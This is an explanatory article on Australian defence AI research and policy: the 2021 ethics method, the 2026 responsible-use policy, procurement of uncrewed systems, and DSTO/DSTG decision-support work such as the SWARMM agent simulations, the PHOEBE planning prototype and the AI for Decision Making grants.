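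In Australia, much of the work went through the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre in Brisbane, a partnership of companies, universities and DSTG. The Next Generation Technologies Fund was to give the centre $50 million over seven years. Scholz moved there from DSTG. One product of the centre's work was Athena AI, software that identifies civilians and protected objects, such as hospitals, to help people make lawful decisions about targets.

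### The 2021 ethics method

The centre also helped to produce *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*. It held a workshop in Canberra with DSTG and Plan Jericho, the air force's innovation program, from 30 July to 1 August 2019, and 104 people from 45 organisations attended. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) released the resulting report on 16 February 2021.

The organisers asked participants to enter ethical propositions on an online platform, attach evidence for or against them, and vote. Only 56 of the 104 participants used the platform. They entered 84 propositions and 227 pieces of evidence, which ranged from Wikipedia articles to peer-reviewed papers. The organisers kept propositions that had strong evidence, more than 80 per cent agreement and enough contributors. After further consultation within Defence, they arranged the results into 20 topics under five "facets".

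| Facet | Question | Example of an issue |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for AI? | Whether a commander understands the system well enough to answer for it |
| Governance | How is AI controlled? | Whether a person can intervene quickly enough to help |
| Trust | How can AI be trusted? | Whether a supplier's software contains a hidden way in |
| Law | How can AI be used lawfully? | Whether the system recognises a red cross or a surrender |
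| Traceability | How are the actions of AI recorded? | Whether investigators can reconstruct a decision |

The procedure favoured ideas that were already popular and easy to support with a link. The organisers had also seeded the platform with propositions from an existing engineering guide. Devitt and colleagues called the data patchy and recommended more workshops. Devitt declared that she owned the platform.

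The discussion of law includes a modest proposal by Scholz and a colleague, Galliott, for a "minimally just" AI. It would only block plainly forbidden attacks, for example by diverting a missile from a building marked with a red cross, and would not choose targets. But an enemy could paint red crosses on its ammunition stores. Although that would be a war crime, the software would still need a way to deal with it.

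The method's practical part consists of three tools:

- **A checklist** asks developers to describe the military setting, the decisions that the AI will support, its work with human operators and the ethical framework they have chosen. They must also bring in experts and test the system properly.
- **A risk matrix** records each ethical issue, the planned action, the person responsible, the timetable and the progress made.
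- **A Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan** is for larger projects above a certain level of ethical risk. In it, a contractor explains how its software will meet the government's legal and ethical requirements.

In the risk matrix, developers estimate the risk to the project's objectives if they leave an issue unaddressed, but the more important risk is often to people outside the project.

This technical report carried a disclaimer that it did not represent an official position of Defence, and the three tools were still under internal review when it was published. In July 2021 DSTG published a trial application, *Case Study*, with the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and the Australian National University. It concerned an imagined command and control system and used seven hypothetical scenarios. According to the Department of Defence, the researchers recommended further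 tools and a full set of definitions. Because the system was imagined, the trial could find gaps in the method but could not show whether a contractor under pressure to deliver would follow it.

### The 2026 policy

Five years later, in March 2026, the Australian Department of Defence published binding requirements in its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The policy covers AI from research to retirement, so it applies to DSTG's laboratories as well as to units in the field. It requires lawful use, controls proportionate to the risk, and adherence to five principles: accountability, reduction of bias and harm, explainability, consideration of the effects on people, and reliability and security.

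The policy covers some of the same subjects as the 2021 method but does not mention it or require its three tools. Its main addition is the Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for an AI system at each stage of its life. When a system passes from the people buying it to the people using it, the outgoing officer must document its risks and limits, and Defence must record the transfer. For AI in weapons, staff must seek early legal advice on whether the system needs a review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check that new weapons are lawful.

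This settles a question that the workshop had left open, but it carries a risk that Devitt and colleagues had described, the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. An officer who inherits a poorly tested vehicle could be blamed in this way. The policy partly guards against this by keeping earlier officials accountable for their own decisions.

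The policy lists several possible arrangements, including direct human oversight and machines working with other machines, and makes the Accountable Officer responsible for choosing a suitable one. It does not require a person to approve every action. The small robot, for example, could have close supervision near civilians and much less in an empty building.

### From research to equipment in service

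The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank, published criticism in December 2025 that Australia is slow to turn such research into fielded systems. At the August 2026 press conference, a journalist raised a related complaint that the ADF does not buy Australian equipment. According to the Australian Department of Defence transcript (2026), Admiral Hammond replied by naming the uncrewed vessels Bluebottle, Speartooth and Ghost Shark, and added that he did not have "an unlimited wallet".

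Ghost Shark, a large uncrewed submarine, is the best of these examples for DSTG. Anduril Australia designed and builds the vehicle, and developed it in partnership with the navy and DSTG under a 2022 agreement. In September 2025 the government committed $1.7 billion to a fleet, which is fast for defence purchasing.

Ghost Bat, Defence's other usual example, is an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Boeing's Australian arm developed it with the air force, and it first flew in 2021. It is good evidence that Australia can produce an advanced autonomous aircraft, but weaker evidence that DSTG's own research reaches the ADF quickly.

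Some critics worry instead that Australia will adopt military AI too quickly. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, who edited *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a special issue of the *Australian Army Journal*, question calls for the country to speed up military AI and compress its regulation. They ask whether the arms race is as inevitable as people say, and point out that civilians are often harmed when military technology goes wrong. Both criticisms could be right, since a department can be slow to buy a vehicle and still test it too little.

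At the same press conference, a journalist asked Hammond whether he would support an international agreement banning fully autonomous weapons. He said that this was "a decision for government" and that the ADF wanted the benefits of uncrewed systems while reducing the risks. He cited Ghost Shark, whose AI lets it behave much like a crewed submarine and put the safety of mariners first. The journalist then asked whether Australia would inevitably follow if its enemies took people out of the loop. Hammond replied that strategic thinkers usually win wars and spoke about the value of allies, but did not say whether Australia would follow.

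## AI for military decision-making

Decision-support software gathers or interprets information, or proposes a course of action, but leaves the decision to a person. Suppose an officer is watching the sea north of Darwin. Software could work out that a radar track, a radio signal and a satellite photograph all come from the same ship. It could also infer from the ship's course that the ship is probably going to meet another vessel. It could propose sending a particular patrol aircraft, or simulate the officer's own plan to check whether the aircraft has enough fuel.

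Mistakes in one of these jobs carry over to the next. If the software has merged two ships into one, even a sensible plan will send the aircraft to the wrong place, and the officer may see only the plan.

In August 2026, Monro argued that AI helps most when decisions are urgent and there is too much information. DSTO scientists had made much the same argument thirty years earlier. Goss and Murray (1996) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aircraft Systems* that pilots had to decide quickly while their lists of options grew exponentially, and that some computer assistance was highly desirable.

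They broke air combat into phases: detecting an aircraft, identifying it, inferring what its pilot intends, assessing the threat, then generating and choosing tactics. Inferring intentions makes combat harder than diagnosing an engine fault, because the pilot may be trying to mislead the opponent.

### Simulated pilots

DSTO's longest line of work on the subject began with simulations for analysts. Murray started the research in 1989, in a division that advised the air force on tactics and equipment. The division's computer models handled the physics of aircraft, radars and missiles well but human decisions badly. Programmers wrote each tactic as a very large tree of conditions, in languages such as FORTRAN. Changing a tactic meant changing the program, and pilots could not easily read the code to judge whether the tactic was realistic.

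An alternative was to put real pilots in simulators, but DSTO could not expect to afford enough simulated cockpits for a strike by many aircraft. In 1990 it invited proposals from four contractors, received two, and funded both. The Swinburne Institute of Technology proposed modelling how a pilot thinks, including how pilots differ from one another. The Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne proposed a system for representing and selecting tactics, which DSTO could use sooner. That work led to the Smart Whole Air Mission Model (SWARMM).

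SWARMM's pilots were "belief-desire-intention" agents. The three terms come from psychology, but here each refers to stored data. An agent's beliefs are its record of its surroundings, which may be wrong. Its desires are its objectives, which may conflict, and its intentions are the plans it has adopted and is carrying out.

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) uses air traffic control to explain why an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions. A system may have to land one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while making the most of the runway, and the wind may change before it has finished calculating. If it reconsiders everything at each change, it may spend its time calculating, but if it never reconsiders, it may follow a landing sequence that the wind has already ruined. Storing its intentions lets the system keep to a plan and reconsider only when something important happens.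 This assumes that it can recognise an important change at once, which is difficult in air combat because the enemy tries to hide such changes.

A 1992 paper by Lucas, Rao and others, which Goss and Murray reprinted, describes an earlier prototype with the same basic design. One of its examples is a fighter that has to evade an enemy aircraft. The cycle runs roughly as follows:

1. **Update beliefs.** The simulator sends the agent its own position and the range and direction of other aircraft. Suppose the agent's beliefs now include two missiles in flight, one from each side.
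2. **Adopt a goal.** A "team agent", which makes decisions for a group of aircraft, finds that this aircraft is under threat and tells it to evade. The aircraft's agent now has the goal of choosing an evasive path.
3. **Find a plan.** The agent searches a library of plans written by analysts. Each plan specifies what triggers it and when it applies. One named Simple Evade fits.
4. **Commit.** The agent adds Simple Evade to its intentions.
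5. **Act.** The plan is a small flow chart. If the fighter had no missile in flight, it would turn directly away from the enemy. Because both sides have missiles in flight, it turns as hard as it can, but only as far as its radar can still point at the enemy, presumably so that it can keep guiding its own missile.
6. **Repeat.** The simulator moves all the aircraft and sends new information. The agent continues with its plan unless a new belief or goal triggers another.

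An analyst who found this too crude could add branches for the time left before the missile hits. With less than 10 seconds left, the fighter would make the hard turn. With 10 to 20 seconds left, it would spiral while keeping its radar locked on the enemy, and with more than 20 it would turn away completely. The analyst would change the diagram without changing the physics, then run the battle again.

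SWARMM's main purpose was to let DSTO quickly test and compare tactics for the air force, including tactics for whole teams. An early trial had six aircraft, two defending against four attackers, and the developers were working towards forty.

The agents could use only the tactics in their library. That made them predictable, and a pilot could look at a diagram and object to it, but they could not invent a new tactic as a clever enemy might. The simulation as a whole was also hard to check. Analysts could compare the radar or missile model with experimental data, but according to Goss and Murray, only a comparison with studies involving real aircrew could establish confidence in the overall result. They did not report such a comparison for SWARMM.

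### From simulations to aids for commanders

Lucas and Goss (1999) wrote in *The Potential for Intelligent Software Agents in Defence Simulation* that SWARMM encouraged DSTO to build more simulations of this kind. One was BattleModel, intended for studying the airborne early warning aircraft that Australia planned to acquire. Lucas and Goss judged the early applications highly effective, although Lucas worked for the company that sold JACK, the agent software that DSTO was by then using.

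*Interchanging Agents and Humans in Military Simulation* (Heinze, Goss and colleagues, 2002) provides better evidence of practical use. It describes two systems that defence analysts used to advise the ADF on maritime surveillance and patrol. Agents made the tactical decisions in one system, and air force crews took the agents' places in the other. The developers found it easier to add people to a system designed for agents than to add agents to one designed for people.

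DSTO also tried to help people with real decisions, with mixed results. Its aircraft researchers built an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from a specialist, to help estimate how far an aircraft could fly with a given load. They hoped air force staff could then make these estimates with little help from DSTO. But the specialists' judgement was hard to reduce to rules, and two experts would often reach similar answers by apparently different methods. DSTO decided that full automation wasn't worth the cost. The program remained useful as a guide, but only to someone who already knew aeronautical engineering.

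Another program looked for low-altitude routes on which hills would hide an aircraft from radar. It used A*, a search method that ranks partial routes by their cost so far plus an estimate of the cost still to come. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* is certain to find the lowest-cost route. The researchers tried giving up that guarantee to speed up the search. To their surprise, the program examined fewer possibilities but needed more computing overall.

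Goss and a colleague, Pearce, demonstrated software for interpreting a situation, which named parts of a pilot's plan while the pilot was still carrying them out in a flight simulator. Learning what an enemy was doing after the enemy has done it is of little use to a commander. By 1999 DSTO was also using JACK in a system for land commanders, where it managed the collection of information for analysing what an enemy might do next. This system used agents to support decisions, whereas earlier work had used them to simulate decisions.

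### PHOEBE

The recent work is more ambitious because it covers several services and levels of command at once. According to the Department of Defence, Dr Gaertner, leader of the STaR Shot on agile command and control, argued that existing command methods suited traditional warfare but could not keep up with new technology and threats. One proposed solution was to let commanders delegate more authority.

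PHOEBE, the program's planning prototype, is a digital twin of a military force and the communications that connect its parts. A digital twin is a computer model of something real, kept up to date with live data. InnovationAus reported that DSTG planned to develop the prototype from July 2022 to June 2024 and looked for contractors to build some of it.

The design included a component named LiveLink, which would bring in information from outside systems, including those that track ships and aircraft. A connectivity model would determine which units could communicate, over which links and in which formats. Other components would simulate electronic warfare, such as radar jamming, and keep the simulations synchronised.

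Planners at two levels of command would use PHOEBE to plan a strike combining weapons with electronic warfare. According to iTnews' *Defence wants a digital twin to model battle missions*, they could then check the plan against a set of questions, including whether the forces could reach the target, whether they had enough fuel and time, and whether their communications would work together.

Suppose a plan has two fighters striking a coastal radar at 14:00 while a third aircraft jams it. At noon, the fighters' refuelling tanker is delayed by half an hour. The planner enters the change, and the model shows that the fighters can still arrive on time but cannot get home. Moving the strike to 14:30 solves the fuel problem, but by then the jamming aircraft will have lost its link to the headquarters. Staff can find such conflicts by hand, but this takes time, and they may have to start again at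 the next delay.

This is a good use for a computer, and much of it needs no machine learning. Neither account of the tender mentions machine learning, although the Department of Defence says the STaR Shot team held workshops in 2022 on using AI and digital twins for command and control. PHOEBE's checks can show that a strike is possible, but not that it is wise or lawful, and a wrong position in the live data could make an impossible plan look feasible.

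DSTG planned to demonstrate the prototype internally every three months and finish with a "graduation exercise" before the end of 2024. PHOEBE was still a prototype when the 2024 strategy came out. Defence doesn't appear to have published the outcome of the exercise or to have announced that a headquarters uses PHOEBE on operations.

### The AI for Decision Making Initiative

While developing its own prototypes, DSTG also sought outside ideas. In March 2020 it began the AI for Decision Making Initiative with the Office of National Intelligence, which coordinates Australia's intelligence agencies. The budget was about $5 million, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Artificial intelligence to improve decision-making* (2021).

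The funders published a list of 23 challenges, and applicants proposed a short project on one of them. In the first round, an individual could receive up to $20,000 for three months' work, according to the Department of Defence. The examples in Defence Connect's *DST, ONI to award grants for artificial intelligence solutions* include measuring bias in facial recognition, detecting deceitful or persuasive writing, and studying how people respond to a system's explanations of its results.

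Most of these topics concern the interpretation of data more than a commander's choice of plan, and they probably interested the intelligence agencies at least as much as the ADF. Some were closer to DSTG's older work, such as training models with data from simulations. Two University of Melbourne researchers, Chris Baker and Jeremy Silver, each received $20,000 for projects on this topic, according to the university's *Competitive grant funding awarded to Melbourne Centre for Data Science Research Fellows*.

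The second round, in 2021, offered funding for up to 50 pilot projects, according to the Defence Innovation Network's *Artificial Intelligence for Decision Making Initiative Round Two Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). The maximum grant was again $20,000 for three months. For 2022, the funders set 30 challenges and raised the grant to a fixed $30,000, according to DSTG's *Artificial Intelligence for Decision Making Initiative 2022*. iTnews' *Defence will fund 50 applications to solve AI problems* reported that the funders planned to support up to 50 applications.

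The funders kept the grants small so they could try many ideas and then invite the most promising researchers to apply for more funding. Fifty grants of $20,000 cost $1 million, which left money in the budget for larger awards. The University of Adelaide and a company, MTX Group, jointly received $100,000 for research on using AI to model uncertainty, according to Public Spectrum's *University of Adelaide and MTX Group conduct collaborative AI research*.

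In November 2021, Darryn Reid, the DSTG scientist who had co-edited the book on trusted autonomy, judged the initiative a success. He said it had connected people who had been working in isolation and built a community of AI researchers, none of whom had worked on defence or national security before. His colleague Simon Ellis-Steinborner said the return on investment "could be considerable". The Australian Department of Defence also mentioned promising research on facial recognition and on extracting intelligence from text. These results are reasonable for a scheme of this size, but they concern research and recruitment. A method can be tested on a sample of data in three months, but that is seldom long enough to find out whether it helps an analyst make better decisions.

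### Larger contracts and the Defence AI Centre

ASCA has since spent much more on the same subject. In January 2026 it announced 14 contracts worth almost $40 million in its Decision Advantage round, after receiving 123 submissions. The round covered seven areas of technology, including AI agents and foundation models (large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks).

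The average contract was worth about $2.8 million, more than 90 times the value of a 2022 grant. One contract went to the University of Technology Sydney for work on naval maintenance, which is relevant to command because a commander can only plan with ships that are fit to sail.

The new agents, which use foundation models, work very differently from SWARMM's. An analyst could open the diagram of a SWARMM plan, such as Simple Evade, and see why the fighter had turned. A foundation model can deal with situations for which nobody has written a plan, but it has no such diagram to inspect, so its users have to rely much more on testing.

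The Defence AI Centre coordinates the adoption of AI across the department, while DSTG does and commissions research, but their work overlaps. The centre was a partner in the AI for Decision Making Initiative by May 2021, and in 2022 successful projects could go on to further work through the centre, according to iTnews.

### Objections from the campuses

Some students object to any military research at universities. In May 2024, members of the group Unimelb for Palestine occupied a building at the University of Melbourne and demanded that the university disclose and cut its ties with weapons manufacturers. They argued that these ties made the university complicit in war. The protesters left after the university agreed to disclose more about its research grants, within the limits of confidentiality and national security law, but it did not agree to end the research.

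The protest was about weapons companies and the war in Gaza, not DSTG's small grants. But the objection also applies to the grants, and in one respect more strongly. Reid counted it as an achievement that the initiative had introduced "an entirely new cohort of researchers" to defence problems, which is what the objectors want to prevent.

Defence argues that Australia needs its own expertise in AI and that much of this expertise is in the universities. Ellis-Steinborner also argued that commanders and analysts must make decisions with serious consequences whether or not they have good information, so it is better to give them every chance of getting them right. That is a fair answer to people who accept that Australia needs armed forces and doubt only whether academics should help them. It won't persuade people who think better decisions will just make the forces more effective in wars they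 should not fight.

The subject of the research also makes some difference. Work on bias in facial recognition could protect people from wrongful arrest as well as wrongful attack. A university can publish such work, whereas outsiders have much less information for judging a classified project.

### Do the tools improve decisions?

Ellis-Steinborner's argument depends on the tools helping, and there is little published evidence that they do. Analysts used the maritime simulations to advise the ADF, which suggests that they found them worthwhile but doesn't show that the simulations improved the advice. A fair test of PHOEBE would be to give similar planning problems to two groups of staff officers, one with the software and one without, and compare how long they took and how many faults remained in their plans. Some problems should contain false data, to test whether the officers using PHOEBE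 still notice it.

More information doesn't guarantee a better decision. At a workshop that Goss organised in 1991, the researchers King and Kline pointed out that people can hold to their view of a situation despite clear evidence against it. Even a display that combines all the sensor data perfectly will not help a commander who has already decided what the data must mean.

The most recent published experiment concerns training for air battle managers, who direct military aircraft from the information on their screens. DSTG, Macquarie University and the simulation company PLEXSYS added AI agents to the software for a combat operations trainer, and participants could not tell the agents from human role players, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *The training force of the future* (2026).

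DSTO had wanted something similar in the 1990s for air traffic controllers, whose instructors sat in another room and played the pilots. The best speech recogniser it tried could identify up to 97 per cent of words, but only after each user had spent several hours training it. Lucas and Goss described how trainees facing simulated opponents soon learned the program's patterns and practised predicting the software instead of practising their military skills.

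Agents that pass for people may well overcome that problem, and they could let air battle managers practise more often without needing many role players. But a convincing agent can still teach bad habits, for example by reporting more clearly than a frightened pilot would. To check for this, DSTG would have to compare how the trainees later perform when working with real crews.
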